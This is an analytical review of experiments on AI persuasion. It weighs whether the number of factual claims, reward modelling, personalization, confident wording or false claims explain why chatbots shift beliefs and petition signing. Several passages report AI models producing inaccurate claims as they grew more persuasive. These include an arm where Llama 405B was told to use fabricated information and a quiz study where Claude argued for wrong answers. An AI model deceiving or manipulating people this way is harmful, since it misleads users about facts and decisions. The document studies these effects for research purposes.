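| Just-the-Facts | 1,340 | 33.2 | 2.5 | 11.6 |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| No Facts | 829 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

The last column gives the change from before to after the conversation, since this experiment had no control group. In the second experiment's control group, belief fell by 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated. The other four conditions changed how the researchers presented the conversation or measured the belief, for example by describing the conversation as a debate or warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief fell by 9.1 to 13.3 points in those conditions, and none differed credibly from the baseline.

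Only the No Facts condition did clearly worse than the baseline, by 7.2 points (95 percent interval 2.8 to 11.4). The gap was wider among people whose theory a web-searching model had rated false or mostly false. In that group, belief fell by 13.4 points in the baseline condition, 16.3 in Concise and 2.9 in No Facts.

### What the short answers can show about words and claims

The Concise and No Facts conditions suggest that persuasion doesn't depend simply on the amount of text. The No Facts AI wrote about 40 percent more words than the Concise AI but reduced belief less than a third as much, so something in the content of the Concise messages mattered a great deal.

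The number of claims may not explain the No Facts result, because the prompt also removed reasoning and alternative explanations, and the AI filled the space with other material. In 91 percent of conversations, its first message asked the person to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It also used far more stories and metaphors. Only 0.7 of its 7.1 claims per conversation were specific empirical statements, compared with 12.5 of 26.2 in the baseline condition. Costello and colleagues therefore warn that the Concise and No Facts conditions "differ in kind" and cannot be used to work out how many claims an AI needs.

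In the Concise condition, the AI wrote 52 percent fewer words and made 32 percent fewer claims than in the baseline, but belief fell by 2.7 points more. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 points less than the baseline to 6.9 points more. If each claim added 0.30 points of persuasion, as in the 2025 political experiments, making 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, which is outside the interval. The 0.30 estimate comes from opinions about British policies and may not apply to conspiracy beliefs, but the result is evidence against the idea that every claim adds a fixed amount of persuasion.

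Claims could still matter despite this result, because the short messages had fewer claims but may also have been easier to read and remember. These two differences could offset each other. If brevity added 5 points and the lost claims subtracted 2.3, the net gain would be the 2.7 points observed.

When the AI had to be brief, it also seems to have mostly dropped friendly material and kept its rebuttals. GPT-4o rated each conversation's first message on 16 persuasion strategies, which the researchers grouped into five broader ones. The Concise messages scored 1.12 standard deviations lower than the baseline on building rapport but only 0.35 lower on facts and evidence. The remaining claims were probably better than average, so their number understates how much of the argument survived.

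Just-the-Facts is the closest either study comes to changing the number of claims while keeping length about the same. The AI made 7 more claims than in the baseline condition and wrote 9 percent more words. The fall in belief was almost identical, with a difference of 0.6 points (−3.7 to 4.9). That interval includes the 2.1 points that 7 claims would add at 0.30 points each, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra claims helped. It also has the same problem of offsetting changes as Concise, because the AI was no longer trying to persuade and its rapport score fell by 1.42 standard deviations.

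### Counting claims and answering the person's argument

The researchers pooled 1,963 conversations from both experiments to test whether people who heard more claims changed their beliefs more, adjusting for initial belief, experiment and conspiracy topic. Each additional specific empirical claim was associated with a change of about −0.003 points in how far belief fell (interval −0.10 to 0.09). Each claim based on reasoning about the theory, for example that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret for 50 years, was associated with a 0.27-point larger fall, though the interval included zero. Moral and political claims were associated with smaller falls in belief.

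These results are observational, so differences between participants could hide a real benefit. But in the same data, messages that scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence, a separate measure from the count, went with a 4.9-point larger fall in belief. A high score means that the AI rebutted the person's specific claims, pointed out flaws in their reasoning and offered other explanations.

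In the baseline condition, messages with more claims scored lower on rebuttal (correlation −0.30). An AI that lists many facts about the moon landing may spend less of its message on the one photograph that made the person doubt it. This fits the suggestion by Costello and colleagues that what matters is finding the right counterevidence for each person, not the volume of facts.

The researchers' attempt to split the No Facts result into an effect through the AI's strategies and a direct effect shows how fragile such estimates can be. In their calculation, changes in the AI's strategies account for a loss of 16 points, mostly through the lower facts-and-evidence score. The total loss was only 8 points, so the remaining direct effect has to be a gain of about 8. This mismatch probably arises because the No Facts messages scored so low that the calculation extends a relationship measured among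 ordinary messages far beyond its usual range. The researchers say these figures are not proportions mediated.

### Replacing the conversation with one message

The second experiment, with 903 people, used GPT-5.2. Some participants had the full three-round conversation, and others read a single message that the AI wrote in response to their reasons for believing the theory. The single message contained 18.8 claims on average and the full conversation 42.6. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the single message and by 14.6 after the conversation, an estimated difference of 2.8 points with an interval that just includes zero (−0.1 to 5.7). Relative to the control group, whose belief changed little, the single message had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect.

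This cut was about the same size as the one in the expert-persuader experiment, roughly 24 claims compared with 25. Persuasion fell by 2.8 points, or about 0.12 per claim if the whole loss came from the missing claims. The AI also couldn't answer objections in a single message, so the true loss per claim could be lower. The two studies differed in subjects, scales and ways of counting, so the similarity between 0.12 and 0.17 is suggestive at best. In both, the AI lost more than half of its claims but kept most of its persuasive effect.

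The results do not conflict with the finding that brevity was harmless in the first conspiracy experiment. Concise messages there averaged almost 200 words, more than three times as long as those of the constrained AI, and the person didn't have to wait for them. An AI might stay as persuasive after losing a third of its claims but become less persuasive after losing two thirds, especially if claims add less once there are already many.

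### The comparison that is still missing

Neither study sets the number of claims directly while keeping length fixed. A cleaner experiment would give the AI the same number of words and the same delay in every condition, and randomly assign it to make, say, 4, 8 or 16 claims per conversation. Researchers would still have to decide what replaces the missing claims. If the AI used the spare words to explain its remaining claims, the experiment would compare more claims with fewer, better explained ones. If it used them for small talk, the low-claim condition might do badly because the text was dull.

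Costello and colleagues similarly suggest varying the amount of evidence in finer steps, and separately varying how the AI selects, sources and personalizes it. They also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who found that AI canvassers lost much of their persuasiveness in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections when the researchers kept them from using factual claims. This extends the No Facts result to voting, but removing all facts does not show how persuasion changes between 10 claims and 30.

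It is also unclear how far the conspiracy results apply to political opinions. A conspiracy theory is a belief about what happened, so evidence can contradict it directly. But someone who opposes free buses may accept every fact about passenger numbers and still object to the taxes that would pay for the buses.

Both studies, and even a perfect experiment of this kind, can show only how much persuasion each claim adds. Finding out whether larger or persuasion-trained models make more claims requires comparing models, as the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did. The baseline conversations in *Just the Facts* had 26 claims for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-5.2, but the two models talked with different groups of people in separate experiments, and they differ in far more than size.

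## Which other features of the messages could explain the gains?

Better choice of arguments is the most plausible alternative to claim density as an explanation for the gains, especially those from reward modelling, which made AI much more persuasive while adding only about one claim per conversation. Longer messages, confident language, personalization and false claims seem less likely to explain the gains. But researchers have tested length and confident language mainly by comparing AI with human persuaders, which doesn't show what changes when a model gets larger or receives more training.

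### How much do the claims leave unexplained?

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. They also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations as a reward model, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

Reward modelling made Llama 8B and Llama 405B 2.3 pp more persuasive on average. Llama 8B's persuasive effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But reward modelling added only 1.15 claims to the average conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the added claims account for about 0.35 pp, or 15 percent of the average gain.

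The table repeats this calculation for other kinds of post-training.

| Change in post-training | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) | Added claims per conversation | Gain the claims would carry (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, Llama models | 2.32 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Reward modelling, developer post-trained models (third study) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
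| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | about 7 | about 2.1 |

The gain from fine-tuning is too small to distinguish from zero. The last row is approximate. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims with the information prompt and between 8 and 10 with each of the others, which gives an average of 10 to 12 over all eight prompts. The August version averaged 3.9 claims.

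The claims could therefore explain more than half of the gain from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, but only a small part of the gain from reward modelling. To explain all of the Llama models' gain, each extra claim would have to add about 2 pp, almost seven times the estimate from the prompts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that claim density explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects that their experimental conditions produced, and 75 percent among developer post-trained models. These figures combine all the levers, and the prompts changed the number of claims far more than reward modelling did. In the third study, the average number of claims ranged from 2 with moral reframing to 22 with the information prompt. Claim density can therefore explain much of the overall variation even if one of the levers works mostly in some other way.

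### Longer messages

A model that makes more claims usually writes more, and long messages might persuade people simply by looking well researched. In the 2026 contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words into the same regression, and claims had the stronger association with persuasion. The paper's main text doesn't give the two coefficients, so it doesn't show whether length added anything beyond the number of claims.

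The result is somewhat stronger than it looks. A computer can count words exactly, but the automated count of claims contains errors. When two predictors are correlated, a regression usually gives more weight to the one measured with less error, yet the number of claims was still the stronger predictor.

In another regression, the researchers adjusted for the logarithm of the number of claims, which treats a rise from 5 to 10 as equal to a rise from 10 to 20. The remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.9 pp without the constrained AI and 1.4 pp with it, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Before the adjustment, the AI was 4.6 to 8.2 pp ahead of the groups of humans in the first experiment.

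If the regression measures the effect of claims correctly, little of the AI's lead is left for length or any other feature to explain. But the number of claims was not randomly assigned, so the regression may overstate how much of the lead claims explain. The regression also has few comparable conversations, because AI and human persuaders make such different numbers of claims.

Neither regression compares small models with large ones, or the same model before and after post-training. A larger model might write longer messages as well as make more claims, and these analyses can't show which change would matter more.

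### Confident language

People may also find AI persuasive because it sounds sure of itself. The main evidence comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In its main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A fifth of them took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

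Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent of the time with a human. To look for the reason, the researchers measured five features of the persuaders' messages. Three were kinds of words that express certainty or doubt:

- maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally"
- boosters, such as "deeply"
- hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably"

The other two features were the number of words and the emotional tone.

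In a mediation analysis with all five features, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points (95 percent interval 0.7 to 2.7) of the roughly 8-point gap. No other feature's contribution was distinguishable from zero, so Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may come partly from its willingness to make extremely confident claims.

But the estimate for the number of words was more than three times as large, at 4.8 points, and very uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. The data are therefore compatible with length explaining most of Claude's advantage or none of it. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the humans. Fact-checkable claims were not among the five features, so the word-count estimate may partly reflect their effect.

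Maximizers are also a crude measure of confidence. The researchers counted these words regardless of how the persuader used them, so "I'm not completely sure" would count as a sign of confidence. They note that maximizers may simply accompany some other feature of AI writing that they didn't measure.

A follow-up with the LLM DeepSeek v3 gives another reason for doubt. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was about as persuasive overall as the human persuaders from the first experiment. The analysis again estimated a positive contribution from maximizers, this time 1.6 points, but something else in DeepSeek's messages seems to have offset it.

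In the 2026 contest, by contrast, confident wording does not appear to explain the AI's advantage. Maximizers and boosters were both rarer in the AI's messages than in the humans'. Hedges were rarer too, but the AI's lead did not shrink when the researchers controlled for all three kinds of word.

The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks. Someone who sounds completely certain may seem to know the answer to a quiz question, but certainty may count for less on whether buses should be free, because that question has no correct answer. Both studies compare AI with humans, so they don't show whether larger models sound more confident than smaller ones, or whether reward modelling favours confident replies.

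### Personalization

The 2025 experiments directly tested personalization, but not length or confident language. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI information about randomly chosen participants in three ways. In the first study, they added the participant's initial rating of the policy and written explanation of that rating to the AI's instructions. Later, they included this information in the fine-tuning conversations and gave it to the reward model. These two methods also used nine other details, such as age, party affiliation, trust in AI and knowledge of politics.

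Across all the methods, personalization added 0.43 pp (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect that was 8.5 pp without it. Each method added less than 1 pp.

Among the chat-tuned models, personalization added only 0.06 pp (−0.54 to 0.66) to persuasion, whereas Llama 405B was 7.5 pp more persuasive than the smallest model. Larger models could still be better at using personal information, but their advantage would have to be very large to explain much of that gap.

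Personalization may account for a little of the gain from reward modelling. In the Llama models, personalization added about 0.9 pp with reward modelling and 0.1 pp without it. About half of the conversations were personalized, so the difference would account for roughly 0.4 pp of the 2.3 pp gain. These estimates are noisy.

This kind of personalization means giving the AI facts about the person in advance, but every model could also learn about the person during the conversation. If a participant wrote that they worried about taxes, any competent model could respond to that worry, and comparing personalized with generic conversations would not measure the effect. A larger model may respond to such worries better, but doing so is closer to choosing a good argument than to targeting people by age or party.

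Human persuaders in the 2026 contest didn't benefit from a personal style either. In 71 percent of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these conversations were no more persuasive than those based on information. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

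### Better arguments instead of more arguments

A conversation might be more persuasive because it contains the right claim rather than many claims. The 2025 prompts show that equal numbers of claims can have quite different effects. In the third study, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation with both the norms prompt, which emphasized that other people agree, and the mega prompt, which let it choose among strategies, but the mega prompt was 2.8 pp more persuasive. The basic prompt led to only 4.3 claims but was still 0.9 pp more persuasive than the norms prompt.

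A plausible reason is that the norms prompt produced claims about other people's opinions. A statement that 60 percent of voters support free buses is fact-checkable, but it doesn't explain why free buses are a good idea. In the claim count, it has the same weight as evidence that the policy helped people get to work.

Reward modelling is well suited to finding better claims. The reward model compared replies that the same model had written with the same prompt and selected the one with the highest predicted effect on opinion. This process doesn't directly reward the number of claims, so a reply with one relevant statistic might score higher than one with three irrelevant ones.

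Participants' ratings fit this explanation. In the Llama models, reward modelling raised ratings of how informative the conversation was by 3.3 points out of 100. Across the eight prompts, the correlation with persuasion was 0.90 for these ratings (95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.00) and 0.77 for the number of claims (0.09 to 0.99). The intervals are so wide that this difference means little, and being persuaded may itself have raised the ratings.

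The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest the same, since rebuttals of a participant's own reasons predicted changes in belief better than the number of claims did.

Even so, the reward model could have improved the replies in other ways, such as by favoring a friendlier tone, a clearer structure, or a question that kept the person interested. It may also have filtered out bad replies. Llama 8B gained 3.0 pp from reward modelling, compared with 2.1 pp for Llama 405B, and a small model is more likely to write confused or off-topic replies. Choosing the best of 12 replies would remove many of these, which would help even if the best reply contained no unusually good argument.

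Reward modelling produced smaller gains for developer post-trained models, with no measurable effect in the second study and 0.8 pp in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. That would limit the gain whether the reward model was choosing better arguments, a better tone or more claims, so the smaller gains don't show which of these features explains the effect.

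In a more direct test, the model would write 12 candidate replies with the same number of claims and about the same number of words. If reward modelling still made the AI 2 pp more persuasive, added claims could not be the reason. Researchers could then have people rate the chosen and rejected replies for relevance, clarity and warmth to see which of these qualities the reward model selects for.

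Better arguments might also explain part of the gain from scale. Larger models can recall more facts and keep better track of a conversation, so they should be better at finding a relevant fact. The 2025 experiments didn't measure how relevant the claims were, so they can't test this.

### False claims

Inaccurate claims might explain some of the gains, because several changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. An AI that can invent evidence can always produce a claim that supports its side.

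To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100, and they counted claims above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the share varied a great deal:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 version.
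- The information prompt reduced the March version's share of accurate claims to 62 percent, from 78 percent with the other prompts.
- Reward modelling lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models.

Fine-tuning is an exception. It raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and slightly increased the number of claims, but it didn't make the models detectably more persuasive.

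False claims can't explain the clean gain from scale, because the larger chat-tuned models were more accurate than the smaller ones. They can't explain much of the gain from reward modelling either. Conversations in the second study contained about five claims on average, so a 2.2 percentage point loss in accuracy would turn one true claim into a false one in roughly every nine conversations. False claims could matter most for the update to GPT-4o.

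The researchers tested this possibility with a regression across all their experimental conditions. In simplified form, it is

opinion change = c + (b × all claims) + (d × inaccurate claims)

where c is a constant. The coefficient d shows whether a false claim adds more than a true one would. Suppose that two conditions both average 20 claims, but the AI makes 5 false claims in one and 10 in the other. If falsehoods are especially persuasive, the second condition should change opinions more, and d should be positive. None of the three studies gave a significant positive value for d.

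The researchers found no evidence that a false claim persuades more than a true one, but this doesn't mean that false claims had no effect on people. If d is zero, a false claim persuades people just as much as a true one.

The effects of true and false claims are also difficult to separate because both kinds increase together. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, or roughly 16 true claims and 7 false ones. The average conversation had about five true claims and one false one.

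Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to change the number of false claims directly by instructing Llama 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the same model under the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion fell by 0.7 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The test is weak because the instruction barely affected accuracy. With ten claims per conversation, it added one false claim in every four conversations.

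The 2026 contest provides better evidence because its AI models ranged from more accurate than the human persuaders to far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI conversations (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. If people responded only to true claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

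Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

Inaccuracy therefore looks like a side effect of the methods that increase persuasion. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a computational social scientist at MIT who co-wrote the 2025 paper, says that an AI that needs a very large number of facts will eventually run out of good ones and use worse ones. This explanation makes sense for conversations with 25 claims or more, but it is less convincing for reward modelling, which reduced accuracy in conversations with only a handful of claims. The reward model may have given higher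 scores to replies with striking, specific claims, which are more likely to be wrong, but the experiments didn't test this.

False claims may also reduce an AI's persuasiveness more when people can check them or talk with it repeatedly. In the quiz experiment, some participants remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues report that these participants then chose Claude's answers 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A single conversation about a policy gives people much less chance to catch the AI being wrong.

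### Opinions and actions

Even if added claims account for part of the gain in opinion change, they may not make people more likely to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, using 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. In two experiments, frontier models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

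Conversations with the persuasive AI increased petition signing by 12.8 pp in the first experiment and 19.7 pp in the second. They also increased support for the petitions, but the effects on support and signing were only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

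These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few data points. The usual approximation gives 95 percent intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The strategies also differed less in their effects on signing than on support, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

The results for the information prompt are better evidence because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second experiment, it was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign.

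| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Mega (any combination of the other strategies) | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions (helping people plan when and how to act) | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation (building up from small commitments) | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

Ratings of how much people had learned showed the same split. In the first experiment, these ratings correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The correlations in the second experiment were almost identical.

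Hackenburg and colleagues explain this with political scientists' distinction between persuading people and mobilizing them. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons may need a reason to spend two minutes signing today rather than more facts about the weapons.

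In the mediation formula, b, the amount each claim adds, therefore depends on the outcome. If a new model made ten more claims per conversation, at 0.30 pp each, they would add 3 pp to its effect on opinions. The petition experiments give no reason to expect a similar increase in signatures, and the second suggests that telling a model to concentrate on facts about the issue could even reduce them.

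Claims may still help get people to act. The information prompt increased signing by 16.2 pp, and it may have worked less well than the other strategies because it left less room for asking the person to sign. The kind of information may also matter. In the donation experiment of the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 give concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percent of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 percent for professional canvassers. But every AI conversation used the same strategy, so the experiment can't show how much those facts contributed.

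None of these experiments measures how scale or persuasion post-training changes what people do. The reward model in the 2025 experiments was trained on changes in opinion, so it was not trained to favor replies that get people to act. A reward model trained on signatures might choose quite different replies, perhaps with fewer claims and more direct requests.

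## Do the returns to added claims flatten at high density?

The returns probably flatten, but the evidence is weaker than the 2026 plot of claims against persuasion might suggest. The estimated gain from one more claim falls from about 0.4 pp in conversations with fewer than ten claims to less than 0.2 pp in conversations with several dozen. These estimates come from different experiments, none of which was designed to test the shape of the curve.

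### A straight line or a logarithm

The 2025 estimate of 0.30 pp per claim is the slope of a straight line, so it implies the 40th claim in a conversation adds as much as the 4th. In the 2026 contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues instead plotted the persuasive effect against the logarithm of the number of claims. The R² of 0.89 across 13 groups of conversations comes from that plot.

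A straight line on a logarithmic axis is a curve on an ordinary one:

effect = c + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of claims, and c and k are constants. Each doubling of n adds about 0.69 × k. One more claim adds roughly k / n, so it adds about a tenth as much at 40 claims as at 4.

This formula has flattening returns built in, so a good fit shows only that flattening is compatible with the data. A test of flattening would fit other shapes to the same points and compare how well they all predict. The main alternatives are a straight line and a saturating curve, which levels off toward a maximum. The main text of the 2026 paper reports only the logarithmic fit, but the researchers have published the measures they computed from the transcripts, so others could run this comparison.

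The high R² does not replace such a test, because a straight line can fit a gently bending curve well. Some of the figures also rest on very few points. The line fitted to the human persuaders alone had an R² of 0.89, but the two experiments in the plot had only four groups of them. With four points, two unrelated variables would produce an R² at least that high about 6 percent of the time.

The logarithmic curve also fails for conversations with no claims, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity at zero. In the second 2025 study, about a quarter of the Llama conversations contained no fact-checkable claims. The curve can therefore describe only conversations in which the AI makes at least a few claims.

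### What one more claim adds on the curve

Two of the 2026 results allow a rough estimate of the slope, which the paper does not calculate. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, while the AI that had to write at human length and speed made about 12 and was 4.2 pp less persuasive.

Going from 12 claims to 37 is 1.62 doublings. If the missing claims explain the whole 4.2 pp loss, each doubling adds 4.2 / 1.62 = 2.6 pp, and k, the coefficient on the log of the claim count, is 4.2 / ln(37/12) = 3.73. One more claim then adds 3.73 / 12 = 0.31 pp at 12 claims, which is almost the same as the 2025 average, and 3.73 / 37 = 0.10 pp at 37 claims, about a third as much. The 95 percent interval for the loss is 2.8 to 5.5 pp, which would give 1.7 to 3.4 pp per doubling.

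This estimate is weak in assuming that the missing claims explain the whole difference in persuasion, because the constrained AI also wrote much shorter messages and sent them more slowly. If those changes reduced persuasion too, the curve is flatter than estimated. Conversation length was not a factor, since the two versions averaged 6.4 and 6.5 turns.

Even if the assumption is right, two points are not enough to determine the shape of a curve. The table shows three curves that pass through both points, and what each predicts if an AI doubled its claims again. The saturating curve has a maximum of 17.4 pp, and its halfway point of 10 claims is an arbitrary choice for illustration.

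| Shape | Formula for the effect of n claims (pp) | Gain from 37 to 74 claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.17 × n | 6.2 |
| Logarithm | 3.73 × ln(n) | 2.6 |
| Saturating curve | 17.4 × n / (n + 10) | 1.6 |

The three predictions differ by a factor of almost four, but the curves are close together inside the measured range. At 21 claims, halfway between 12 and 37 on a logarithmic axis, the straight line and the logarithm differ by 0.6 pp. An experiment would need at least ten times as many conversations as the 2026 comparison to detect that difference reliably. Testing an AI that makes 70 or 80 claims would make it much easier to tell the curves apart.

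### The shape in the 2025 prompts

The 2025 experiments offer a better test in one respect, because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned eight prompts at random and reported the average number of claims and the average opinion for each. The table shows a straight line and a logarithm fitted to those averages, separately for each set of conversations. These fits are not in the paper, but a line with one slope shared across the sets and a separate baseline for each gives 0.30 pp per claim, the same as the researchers' more elaborate estimate.

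| Conversations | Claims, lowest to highest prompt | Line: pp per claim | R² of the line | R² of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Study 1, second conversation | 0.9 to 8.0 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Study 2 | 2.2 to 9.1 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Study 3 | 2.1 to 21.8 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The logarithm fits better in the first set, the line fits better in the second, and they are practically tied in the other two. With eight points in each set, a single unusual prompt can decide which fits better.

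Each additional claim added around 0.4 pp in the three sets where no prompt averaged more than about nine claims, but 0.26 pp in the third study, where the information prompt led to almost 22. This difference is consistent with flattening, but the studies also used different models, which could explain it. The number of claims varied so widely in the third study that it largely determines the overall estimate of 0.30 pp, so that estimate is probably too low for conversations with few claims and too high for those with very many.

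Within the third study, the returns flatten only slightly. The deep canvassing, moral reframing and basic prompts averaged 2.9 claims, the norms, debate and mega prompts averaged 12.4, and the information prompt averaged 21.8. Each step up adds about 9.4 claims. The first step raised average support by 2.5 points and the second by 2.1. The two gains would be equal if support rose linearly with the number of claims, and 3.3 and 1.3 points if it rose logarithmically with the same total gain. The results are closer to the linear pattern, but the comparison is rough because the prompts in the middle group differ by up to 2.8 points.

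These prompts also give a much lower logarithmic slope, with a doubling of claims adding about 1.2 pp across all four sets, compared with 2.6 pp in the 2026 worked example. One possible reason for the gap is the constraint on length and speed. Another is that the 2025 prompts changed more than the number of claims. An AI that follows the storytelling prompt makes few claims, but its stories may persuade people in their own way.

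The results for individual models are also mixed. The gain from the information prompt, divided by the number of claims added, was 0.24 pp per claim for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 0.36 pp for GPT-4.5 and 0.13 pp for Grok-3. Grok-3 made the most claims and had the smallest return per claim, as expected if returns flatten. But GPT-4.5 made more claims than GPT-4o and had a larger return per claim. The difference may come from the quality of the claims.

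### The most persuasive conditions of 2025

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be under the most persuasive settings. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict opinion change from the study, the model, the post-training, the prompt and the use of personalization. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion. To avoid overstating the result, they made each prediction without training the forest on that conversation.

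These conversations contained 22.5 claims and had a persuasive effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 pp for the average condition. The additional 16.9 claims came with an additional 6.5 pp, or 0.38 pp per claim. That is above the 0.30 pp average, so at first sight returns do not flatten up to 22 claims.

But the forest selected conditions for being persuasive, and claims were only one reason they were persuasive. The selected conversations probably also had better models and arguments than average, which would raise the apparent return per claim.

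The comparison can't distinguish a linear relationship from a logarithmic one. The number of claims rose almost exactly fourfold, or two doublings. A straight line at 0.30 pp per claim predicts a gain of 5.1 pp, and a logarithmic curve at 2.6 pp per doubling predicts 5.2 pp. Both leave a little over 1 pp for other factors. The shallower curve from the 2025 prompts predicts only 2.4 pp, which would leave most of the gain to other factors. These conditions are therefore weak evidence against flattening, despite the high return per claim.

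### What the debaters add

The coached debaters provide a test at low claim density. Their claims rose 54 percent, or 0.62 doublings, so the curve from the worked example predicts a gain of 1.6 pp. The gentler curve predicts 0.7 pp, and the straight line predicts 0.5 pp. All three predictions lie well inside the interval for the measured gain of 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching result doesn't favor any of them.

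Comparing the debaters with the AI is more informative. Judging by the rise in their claims, the debaters made about 3.0 claims per conversation before coaching and 4.6 afterwards. The table shows how far each group was behind the unconstrained AI, and the gap expected under two of the curves that pass through both AI conditions.

| Persuaders | Claims per conversation | Measured gap to the unconstrained AI (pp) | Gap on the logarithm (pp) | Gap on the straight line (pp) |
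|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Coached elite debaters | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Constrained AI | 12 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logarithmic curve predicts that the debaters trail by much more than they did. The measured gaps have 95 percent intervals of 4.6 to 7.4 percentage points (pp) before coaching and 2.5 to 5.7 pp after it, and the curve's predictions are above both intervals. The straight line, with a slope of 0.17 pp per claim, predicts gaps within both.

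The true relationship may still be curved. The debaters might have been better than the AI at choosing their few claims, or the constraint might have hurt the AI in ways unrelated to claims. A logarithmic curve fitted to all four groups rises by about 1.5 pp per doubling, close to the 1.2 pp in the 2025 prompts. On that curve, the constrained AI should have lost 2.4 pp, but it lost 4.2 pp. Its short, slow messages could account for the other 1.8 pp.

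The regression by Hackenburg and colleagues that adjusts for the logarithm of claims also suggests that the constrained AI was less persuasive than its 12 claims would predict. Including the constrained AI moves the remaining difference from 0.9 pp in the AI's favor to 1.4 pp in the humans' favor, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

Some evidence suggests that returns are steep at very low density. The random laypeople had a persuasive effect of 4.7 pp, and the debaters had one of 8.3 pp before coaching. The human groups that made more claims were more persuasive, so the laypeople presumably made fewer than the debaters' three. If claims explained the entire 3.6 pp difference, each one would have to add at least 1.2 pp, four times the 2025 average. Claims probably explain only part of the difference, because the debaters were also far more skilled. But even half of 1.2 pp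 per claim would be a larger return than any estimate for dense conversations.

### How much of the reward-modelling gain would claims carry?

If the relationship between claims and persuasion is curved, the value of an added claim depends on how many claims the model was already making. This matters for reward modelling in the Llama models, where the 1.15 added claims would account for about 15 percent of the persuasion gain if each were worth a constant 0.30 pp.

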